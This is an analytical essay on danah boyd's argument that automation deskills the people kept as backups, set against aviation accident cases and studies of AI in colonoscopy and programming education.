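# danah boyd on deskilling, automation and human work alongside AI

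## What boyd asks about AI and skilled work

danah boyd, who writes her name without capitals, is a scholar of technology and society and a professor of communication at Cornell University. On 21 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, she published a post on her blog under the title *Deskilling on the Job*. It concerns people whose work a machine has partly taken over, and especially those whom an employer keeps on so that they can step in when the machine fails. boyd fears that many of them will be unable to, because they will have stopped doing the work themselves, and skills fade without use. "Deskilling" is the general word for such a loss of skill. People apply it to jobs, to individual workers and to whole professions.

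boyd studied teenagers and social media before she wrote about AI, and her best-known book is *It's Complicated: The Social Lives of Networked Teens*. She announced in 2008 that she was joining Microsoft Research, the company's research division, and was still there almost sixteen years later when she wrote *I'm joining the Cornell faculty!* (2024). She started at Cornell in 2025. Along the way she founded Data & Society, a research institute. According to Data & Society's biography of her, she sat on its board from 2013 to 2023, presided over it until 2022 and now advises the institute. Her large project of recent years has been an ethnographic study of the US census, one that relies on long observation of the people who do the work. Tech Policy Press's profile of her gives its aim as understanding how data become legitimate. She announced the resulting book, *Data Are Made, Not Found*,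 for September 2026 in *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI* (2026).

In the 2023 post, boyd draws on a family memory, what she has seen and heard of several professions, and the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's history of the autopilot. None of boyd's writing here is research on how people gain or lose skills, and the post contains no data of her own.

### The two camps

boyd sorts the people who argue about AI and jobs into two camps. Camp Automation expects machines to do away with most jobs. Its progressive wing wants a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work) and other social services, so that people can survive without wages. Most of the rest, in her telling, panic, and refuse to think about how a jobless future would meet the inequality, xenophobia and political polarisation that the United States already has. Camp Augmentation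 expects the jobs to stay and to change.

boyd sides with Camp Augmentation because people who have studied earlier waves of automation have repeatedly seen the fantasy of a fully automatic workplace give way to people working with machines. The obvious objection from Camp Automation is that each earlier machine did one kind of thing, while AI may in time do nearly all of them. boyd does not address this objection in the post, but she may not need to, because her argument about skill requires only a period, of any length, in which machines do most of the work and people have to cover for the failures. The more the machines do in that period, the less practice people get. Near the end, she asks those who dream of automating every job how they would ensure that there are still highly skilled people afterwards.

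boyd puts inequality first among the changes to jobs to look at, both near the beginning of the post and near the end. But she sets it aside to "noodle around for a moment" with deskilling, which she thinks also deserves attention.

Her dissatisfaction with automation as the frame for the whole subject predates ChatGPT. The sociologist Mark Carrigan's *Putting agents, ethics and politics at the heart of our account of platform capitalism* (2018) discusses a short talk in which boyd argued that a story about automation alone hides a "broader anxiety about identities". People react when they can no longer find an identity in their work and notice that institutions no longer support them. Carrigan names the opioid crisis, religious extremism and activism as forms that their response can take. He also thought that the talk raised questions without answering them, which is true of the 2023 post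 as well, though the talk was about what work means to a person and the post is about what the person is able to do.

### Three meanings of deskilling

The word "deskilling" has an older use in the study of labour, going back to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by the Marxist political economist Harry Braverman. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, summarises Braverman's argument in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*. Braverman held that companies were using new science and technology to leave workers in "ignorance, incapacity, and thus in fitness for machine servitude", and that workers become easier to control as they hand over more skilled activity to machines. Newport sees a similar risk in AI programming, where the developer's work may shrink to managing energetic but messy software agents.

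In Braverman's sense, deskilling happens to a job. The employer redesigns it to require less skill, and can then fill it with cheaper workers who have less bargaining power. The blog post *Deskilling Learning* (2019) adds a loss that would not show up in wage figures alone: when factory owners replaced artisans with assembly lines, they also broke up the solidarity that workers had built during years of apprenticeship. In this account, workers don't have to lose their own skills, since a cabinetmaker who takes an assembly-line job can still make a cabinet.

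Skill decay happens to people who have a skill and stop practising it. Their job may demand as much skill as it ever did, at least on paper, but they have less. Failure to acquire skill happens to beginners when junior work disappears, because those routine tasks are how people enter a profession and learn it. If this goes on long enough, the profession as a whole loses the skill, even though no member has forgotten anything.

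boyd uses the one word throughout and does not mark where its meaning changes. She writes of "deskilling junior lawyers", for example, where the lawyers have lost nothing and the machine has taken the tasks from which they would have learned. Still, most of the post is about skill decay and failure to acquire skill. She asks how people will stay able to take over from a machine, and where the next generation of experts will come from. Braverman's theme appears at the edges, in her complaint that new technology tends to bring more intense schedules and a lower status for the skilled, and in her closing fear that AI will serve "to wage war on our own labor forces". Her ranking of topics points the same way. She treats inequality and deskilling as separate questions, and for Braverman they would have been close to a single question, since the redesigned job is how the employer gains power over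 the worker.

One reader, who claims to be in the same camp as boyd, objected to this in a reply titled *“Deskilling” and AI as a Tool*. The reader points out that academics use the term for an industry that comes to need fewer skills, not for people who unlearn things. Lamplighters have vanished, the reader argues, and nobody minds. The reader therefore questions why a person should be kept on a task that a machine does faster and more easily.

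The reply is right about the history of the word, but the lamplighter is a poor match for boyd's cases. A city doesn't need a lamplighter when an electric street lamp fails. boyd has in mind jobs where the old skill is still needed, rarely but urgently, after a machine has taken over the ordinary work. The reply comes close to describing such a job when it says the pilots of the future will be people who can troubleshoot and still land the plane. boyd asks how they will keep those skills. The reply also treats boyd as predicting a world without highly skilled people, which she does not do.

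The three meanings of deskilling call for different remedies. Practice sessions may restore a person's faded skill, but they do not improve the pay or bargaining power of someone whose employer has simplified their job. They also do not help a beginner who has no skill to refresh and needs another way to learn. Evidence about one kind of deskilling does not easily apply to another. For example, an experiment in which experienced workers get worse at a task does not show whether newcomers would have learned it.

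### The argument step by step

Without its examples, boyd's argument runs like this:

1. An organisation gives the routine part of some skilled work to a machine.
2. It keeps people in place as a backup, to watch the machine and to take over if something goes wrong. (The usual name for this arrangement is a human in the loop.)
3. These people now seldom do the work themselves, so they lose practice, and their skill decays.
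4. Beginners used to learn the profession by doing the routine part. The machine does it now, so they lose their training.
5. When the machine fails and control returns to a person, nobody is able to step in.

The numbered steps do not quite form a single sequence, because loss of practice and loss of training both follow from the first. Loss of practice affects people working today, while the lack of beginners becomes a problem later, when today's experts retire. The two losses can also make each other worse, since retraining a rusty colleague takes experienced people, and a profession that trains no beginners will eventually run out of experienced people. boyd thinks such losses can affect a whole country. She mentions manufacturing knowledge in the United States, and countries that have been through a war, but gives each no more than a sentence.

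The problem for beginners also has a cause older than AI. boyd's grandfather could not fly when he joined the Royal Air Force. It taught him, and later sent him away for long periods to learn management. Employers today, she writes, expect most people to arrive with their skills and see no point in training them. Doug Belshaw, in his comment on the post, *AI and work socialisation*, singled this out as the change that matters: "we just don't train people any more". If boyd and Belshaw are right about employers, AI threatens the informal route into a profession when many employers have already stopped offering the formal one.

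An opponent could dispute several steps in the chain. The second step assumes that machines fail often enough, and in such a way, that a person has to step in. boyd offers no argument that AI will stay like this, and if a second machine could take over from the first, the decay of human skill would matter much less for safety. The third step depends on how fast a given skill fades and whether occasional drills are enough to keep it. The fourth depends on whether beginners learn through routine work or just happen to do it while they are learning. These are questions of fact, and the answers may well differ between flying a plane and drafting a contract.

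boyd herself puts the core of the argument as a conditional. If we expect people to take over at crucial moments, she writes, then those people must retain strong skills. An organisation can satisfy this in two ways. It can pay to keep the skills alive, or it can stop counting on the person as a safeguard. What boyd objects to is doing neither, and then holding the person responsible for the crash, a position that Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

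### A warning and not a forecast

In the same spring boyd wrote another post, *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2023), after a three-month sabbatical spent mostly offline. She returned to find people declaring with equal passion that AI would free everyone from drudgery and that it would destroy society. Both claims are deterministic in her sense, because they assume that doing x makes y inevitable, whether y is good or bad. Investors reward this thinking in people who sell technology, and funders and newspapers reward it in critics. In an earlier interview with the ACM, the professional society for computing, boyd discussed *It's Complicated* and said that "deterministic assumptions about technology" frustrated her most, among both zealots and critics.

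boyd argues that some futures are likelier than others, and that a new technology makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. The size of the effect depends on the setting, just as a bridge between two large cities changes more than a bridge to nowhere. Her model is a good doctor, who chooses a treatment for a particular patient without promising a cure, watches what happens and then decides again. She would like to see something similar for AI on a large scale. She observes that pundits predict disruption in one industry after another, but hardly anybody has built the means to find out whether it is happening.

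The post on deskilling fits this way of thinking. boyd describes a process that makes the loss of skill more likely and asks what employers, schools and professions will do about it. She doesn't predict when skills will disappear, how fast they will decline or what share of jobs will be affected. Unlike a forecast, a warning can be sound even if the event never happens, because people may have acted on it. This makes boyd's argument hard to refute as a whole, which is a weakness, though researchers can still test its separate steps.

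On 10 April 2024, boyd gave a lecture at Georgetown University called "Bracing for Impact: AI in the Wild". The university's Center for Digital Ethics announced that she would examine how earlier phases of AI had changed practices at work and push the audience to resist deterministic thinking. In a March 2025 talk, which she published as *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, she returned to the human in the loop and broadened her claim. Skill is now one of several conditions, and the incentives and structures around the person also have to be right. Even a highly skilled backup is of little use without the authority to overrule the machine.

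A few months later, in an episode of the podcast *AI for All Tomorrows* recorded on 24 June 2025, she discussed work but not the loss of skill. She criticised talk of AI's future as inevitable. She compared AI to the early bicycle, whose form was unsettled until one design won, and argued that companies present AI's future as settled because they want to settle it on their own terms. Her research has since moved towards the political economy of AI. She and three colleagues presented a paper on that subject in June 2026, which she introduced in *New Paper Alert*.

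In the 2023 post, boyd mostly asks questions about AI, but she makes two claims about pilots without qualification. She says that years of watching an autopilot have left them less able to take over from it, and that most of those who had to take over could not save the plane. Her warning about AI relies heavily on both claims.

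## Pilots as backup to the autopilot

boyd took her account of pilots from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who worked at Data & Society. Elish had studied the history of lawsuits over autopilots with Tim Hwang, and she wanted to explain why people so often blame the pilot when a largely automated aircraft crashes. Her answer, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), takes its name from the part of a car that crumples in a collision so that the driver doesn't take the force. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator takes the force, as moral and legal blame for events over which they had little control. The technology keeps its good name.

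Under this argument, even a pilot who has lost no skill could end up in a moral crumple zone. boyd's worry about lost practice is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### How the blame reaches the pilot

Elish starts from the fact that pilot and machine share control. In a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, such as a modern Airbus, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and, in normal operation, refuse commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. But US federal regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this.

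Certification then narrows what counts as a fault in the autopilot. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it works correctly by their standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if a startled pilot can't use that time. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. When an accident results from that interaction, the autopilot has met its requirements, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

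The step about certification is the least well supported, because the FAA guidance Elish cites for it applies to small aeroplanes, but her main example is an airliner.

That example is Air France flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so it disconnected and left two relatively young pilots to fly the Airbus A330 by hand. At the same time the flight computers dropped from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, the angle of attack, and lose lift.)

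An altitude alarm sounded. One of the pilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose, and within seconds a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling. His colleague tried to take over. On an Airbus neither pilot can feel what the other is doing with the stick, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. The angle of attack, which should have been about 3 degrees, rose to 23 and later to 41, a reading so extreme that the computer rejected it and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. By then the senior pilot had returned to the cockpit, but he could not help. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

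The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that frozen sensors had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also listed poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and insufficient training among the causes. American news coverage led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

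Elish does not claim that the pilots flew well, and writes that they should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. The phrase "limited control" is ambiguous here, because in alternate law the pilots had more authority over the aircraft than on an ordinary flight but did not understand what it was doing. If that counts as limited control, the crash fits her concept. In that case, the blame was incomplete rather than simply false, since it left out the sensors, the sticks and the training.

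### When the company takes the blame

Elish says that not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error as if it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

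She infers from this that several factors affect whether the operator is likely to be blamed. One is how quickly the accident becomes public. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, whereas a plane crash is news within the hour. Another is what the operator could see. The Therac-25 technician's only sign of trouble was patients who reported pain. The Air France pilots knew something was wrong. So did the control-room operators in another of Elish's cases, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, although their instruments misled them about the cooling water. An operator who knows about a problem and fails to fix it is easy to blame. A third factor is whether the machine worked as designed. The Therac-25 did not, but the Airbus responded as designed after its sensors failed.

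Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones, and one case was still open when she wrote. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found early on that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled Volvo's built-in automatic brakes. Within days of the crash, though, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

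The legal outcome was the one Elish had feared. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, since the NTSB ultimately found that she had been looking at her phone. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works.

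A federal jury in Miami divided the blame differently in August 2025. The case concerned a Tesla that ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, killing one person and badly injuring another. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jurors assigned him two thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

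The verdict limits Elish's prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human still received the larger share of the blame. The case also met one of her conditions for escaping the pattern, because the jury heard the evidence six years after the crash, when lawyers had had time to examine the car's data and the company's conduct. It was also a civil case, in which a company can pay for part of the harm, whereas the Arizona case was criminal and only the driver faced a charge.

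### Whether pilots lose their skill

In *Deskilling on the Job*, boyd adds that pilots lose practice "as the years go by". This loss is central to boyd's argument, while Elish mentions it as one of several things that may have primed the Air France pilots to fail.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made the same point more precisely four decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate, including taking over in a crisis. Experienced operators who have spent a long time monitoring may have lost their skills, yet they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, since they give people the least practice. Bainbridge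 also noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Air France 447 is closer to that last problem, failure to acquire a skill, than to the skill decay described in boyd's sentence about pilots declining over the years. According to Elish, the two junior pilots had significant flying time only in fly-by-wire Airbuses, while the senior pilot had flown a wider range of aircraft. If so, the juniors had probably never fully acquired the skill they needed.

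An experiment on skill decay among pilots supports boyd only in part. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

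The study tested only sixteen pilots and did not follow them over the years, so it cannot show how fast anyone's skills decline. Still, it suggests that boyd's picture of the pilot who can no longer fly is too simple. Pilots seem to retain the manual skills of flying better than the mental ones. That is not very reassuring, because the Air France 447 crew's trouble began when they failed to work out what was happening.

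In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines that manual handling errors were increasing and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. A rule it issued later that year, with a 2019 deadline for the relevant training, requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator through full stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed, both of which the Air France crew faced. So aviation has at least partly taken up one of boyd's two options, paying to maintain the backup's skills. Her warning may apply more strongly to professions that have no simulators and no regulator to require their use.

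### The history behind the claim

boyd's account of how pilots became a backup is loose. She writes that technical experts had built the autopilot in the 1970s, and that the FAA and Congress then decided that planes could do without a navigator but should keep a pilot and copilot. Autopilots are decades older than that, and Elish herself traces attempts at automatic flight control back to the Wright brothers. Navigators were already disappearing from airliners as navigation equipment improved. The great dispute over cockpit crews, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, concerned the flight engineer, the third crew member, who managed the engines and other systems. A task force that President Reagan appointed concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. These mistakes do little harm to boyd's argument, since pilots did end up monitoring more automation with fewer colleagues.

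A larger problem is her statement that "most humans took over and couldn't help the plane recover". Neither boyd nor Elish gives a count. Checking the claim would require a record of every time an automated system disengaged and a pilot stepped in, and successful takeovers rarely leave more than an entry in a maintenance log. Investigators study crashes, so almost all the famous cases are failures. The BEA looked at more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbuses of the same family had lost reliable airspeed at cruising altitude, and found that those crews had kept control. In *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of regulators and industry experts told the FAA that pilots frequently deal with such risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. The group also found weaknesses in how pilots handle an aircraft after automation hands it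 back. Both findings can be true if most handovers are easy and a few are very hard.

Elish adds in a footnote that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. boyd calls the autopilot a tool that made flying safer, but in her 2025 talk she attributes an "increase in accidents" to the AI the industry has added over decades and the pressure on the people working with it. The safety record Elish cites shows the opposite trend over those decades.

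### The landing on the Hudson

Captain Chesley Sullenberger is the exception in boyd's story. On 15 January 2009 his Airbus A320, US Airways flight 1549, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia and lost almost all thrust in both engines. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. In boyd's telling, he had to override both his own equipment and the air traffic controllers, who wanted him to land at Teterboro in New Jersey. In the 2025 talk she adds that the controllers told him not to attempt a water landing, and that he knowingly violated protocol.

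The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* does not support this. The controller first offered runways at LaGuardia. Sullenberger replied that he was not sure he could reach any runway and asked about New Jersey, "maybe Teterboro?" The controller asked whether he wanted to try it, and he said yes. When the controller gave him a heading about half a minute later, he replied, "we can't do it". In the NTSB's narrative, the controller does not order him to go to Teterboro against his judgement or warn him against the river.

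The controller was Patrick Harten, who had worked at the New York radar facility for ten years when he testified to Congress in *We Guide You Home* (2009). According to ABC7 New York, he communicated with 14 people after the bird strike to divert other aircraft and clear runways. He was helping the pilot keep his options open. Sullenberger did not need permission to choose the river, because the regulation that Elish cites gives the pilot final authority. That authority protected his decision, although the regulation also exposes pilots to blame.

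boyd is right that the decision was justified, but the reason she gives in 2025, that the controllers' models left out new construction in New Jersey, is not the NTSB's. The NTSB had pilots attempt the return in a simulator. Of 15 usable runs, eight ended in a successful landing after an immediate turn towards an airport, including one of two attempts at Teterboro. Those pilots knew what was coming. In a single further test, a pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow for the time that a real crew needs to understand the situation and decide. That landing failed. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival.

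boyd has a better case about the computers. The A320 has a protection that keeps the angle of attack below the point of stall, and in the last 50 feet it weakened Sullenberger's attempts to raise the nose and soften the impact. The angle was still about 3.5 degrees short of the permitted maximum. Airbus did not teach pilots that this could happen. But the protection became active because the aircraft was flying too slowly, which the NTSB attributed in part to stress and an overwhelming workload. The protection also let Sullenberger pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall. He had kept it working by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator, before reaching that step in the checklist.

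It is also hard to treat the flight as a handover from a failing autopilot, because geese disabled the engines while the flight computers kept working. boyd says that Sullenberger retrained commercial pilots for emergencies in his spare time. The NTSB's profile of him doesn't mention this work, though it does list 19,663 hours of flying and a past in Air Force fighter jets. Nobody had trained him for this emergency. US Airways pilots practised double engine failure from 25,000 feet, and one engine always restarted. The three-page checklist assumed a similar height, but the geese struck at about 2,800 feet. The *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, which the FAA publishes, do include a failure of information. No system could show the crew that the engines were beyond saving, so they spent valuable time trying to restart them. Sullenberger's experience surely helped, but the case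 gives little evidence about whether less practised pilots would have failed.

### A pilot without authority and a pilot without practice

boyd moves from pilots who have lost practice to Boeing's 737 MAX, which she says took the problem "to the next level by overriding the pilots". These are different failures. An unprepared pilot receives control and does not know what to do with it. On the 737 MAX, the machine kept control that the pilots were trying to take back.

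Boeing had given the MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. boyd's word "overriding" is fair, although pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric trim that moves the tail. A Lion Air crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before the first crash and landed safely. But this authority was very hard to use. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and the crew in Ethiopia used the switches but then could not move the tail by hand at high speed.

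boyd seems to have relied on this kind of case in her 2024 lecture at Georgetown. According to notes by the writer Alex Howard, she described a consistent pattern in which people would have lived if pilots had been able to override a faulty system. Air France 447 does not fit the pattern, because the autopilot had disconnected, the stall protection was gone, and the pilots could control the aircraft as they chose.

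More hours of hand flying would help a pilot in the Air France crew's position, as would sticks that let each pilot feel the other's movements and a stall warning that keeps sounding as the stall gets worse. These changes would not have corrected the MAX's flight control system, MCAS, which relied on one faulty sensor. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the tail, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots returned to the aircraft. Giving pilots more authority can also be risky. If Sullenberger had been able to switch off the angle-of-attack protection, he might have landed more softly or stalled just above the river.

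A designer can also try to remove the handover. Elish recounts that Google did this with its self-driving cars after deciding that it could not reliably return control to a person in the most difficult moments. This takes the person out of the moral crumple zone only if the machine can handle those moments alone.

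## How professionals keep skills and how beginners acquire them

Airlines can send their pilots to a simulator to practise what the autopilot normally does. Most professions have nothing comparable, and in *Deskilling on the Job* boyd argues that their experts lose practice and their beginners lose junior work.

boyd's example of an expert losing practice comes from a surgeon, who told her that Tuesday is the best day for an operation. On Monday the surgeon is rested but a little rusty from the weekend. By Tuesday the rust has gone and the tiredness of the week hasn't set in. boyd says she doesn't know whether this would survive scrutiny, and calls it a sensible myth of the profession. Even if it is true, a skill that comes back after a day at work has hardly decayed. But the remark does point to a practical difficulty. Surgeons who operate more get both more practice and more tired, so a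 change in their results can be hard to explain.

For beginners, boyd's main example is law. Young lawyers do "junk labor", which is dull, doesn't require a law degree and is often easy to automate. A firm that automates it needs fewer young lawyers, and boyd asks who will later do the legal work that machines can't. She also worries that students, who can now cut corners or cheat, may never move on to more advanced skills. Her grandfather learned his job through Royal Air Force training, without depending on menial work. A profession could train its beginners the same way if somebody paid for it.

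boyd doesn't say what it is about junk labour that teaches. A junior lawyer typically drafts a memo, gets it back covered in a senior lawyer's corrections, and revises it. If the corrections do most of the teaching, a machine could write the first draft at little cost to the junior, provided that the senior still goes through it with them. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, doubts that seniors will. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, he says that AI lets senior programmers work faster and better, while younger ones lose the benefit of working with experts.

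### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared doctors' detection rates without AI before and after they began using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their detection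 rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Per 1,000 patients, the doctors would have found an adenoma in 284 before and 224 afterwards, or 60 fewer (95% confidence interval: 16 to 105 fewer). This drop does not mean they missed 60 cancers. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

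To show that AI caused the fall, the researchers would need to know what the same doctors would have found in early 2022 without it. A group of similar doctors without AI in those months could have provided an estimate, but the study had none. The trial did assign examinations at random to AI or no AI, but only after all the doctors had started using the software. Anything else that changed around the same time could therefore have caused the fall.

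Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the busier doctors might have been tired or short of time. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than that count. The patients may also have been different. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results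 had been partly luck.

Explanations of this kind are harder to dismiss because the paper also reports that, with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it.

A change in the patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suspecting that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to rely on it.

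Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. Almost half of the examinations after its introduction were done without it, so the doctors were still practising. Osmani doubted that anyone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect over-reliance, which leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when the software is off. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But a few months later, replying to letters in the journal, they called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field still had to find out whether the effect was real.

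In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who leaves some of the spotting to the software may take more care to expose the whole bowel lining or to judge which growths matter. The Polish study can't confirm this, because it did not measure where the doctors' attention went. They also recommend regular practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on many days. If the fall was real, hospitals will need more than days without AI to preserve doctors' skills.

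### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors' rate changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

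This result is reassuring, but the researchers could have missed a modest loss, especially since three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news about their underlying skill, but a hospital needs its doctors as a backup while it is using the software.

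In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a situation closer to the Polish one. They followed results for three years at a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. The long period is a strength, but it also gave the doctors time to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

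The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. boyd's claim about experts may still be right for doctors who rarely work unaided, but none of these three studies tested such doctors.

### Learning to code with an assistant

boyd complains in her post that employers have few ways of training software engineers on the job. Programming is also where researchers have run one of the clearest experiments on failure to acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who did not know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Afterwards everybody took a quiz without AI.

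The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score gap was largest for debugging, the skill a person needs to find a machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits boyd's view that people can learn from tedious work.

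The developers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two others also let it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the score of the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so perhaps the better learners simply asked better questions.

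The developers in the experiment are an imperfect comparison for boyd's young lawyers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks. A lost half hour of learning may be easy to make up, and the experiment didn't test what happens to somebody who works this way for years.

### When AI helps people learn

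*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite result with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help. Students who had used AI to explain things kept their advantage, while it faded for the few who had mostly let AI write for them.

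The different instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to work as fast as they could, which is closer to what a junior employee hears. The tests also differed, with the students recalling facts about gene editing and the developers finding faults in a program.

Other experiments suggest that people learn less when AI hands them the answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work at first but made them perform worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports larger learning gains from a programming tutor that withholds complete solutions than from an ordinary chatbot, but the study had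 only 54 participants and the tutor's developers ran it themselves.

A trial registered by the economist David Autor, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, tests boyd's legal example more closely. It was designed to find out whether an AI tool for drafting patent claims, together with training in its use, helps lawyers acquire skill. Contractor and Reyes report that when the lawyers later worked without AI, the senior ones did better work but the junior ones did not. This suggests that beginners may lack the expertise they need to learn from a machine's draft, though it doesn't show that the tool harmed them.

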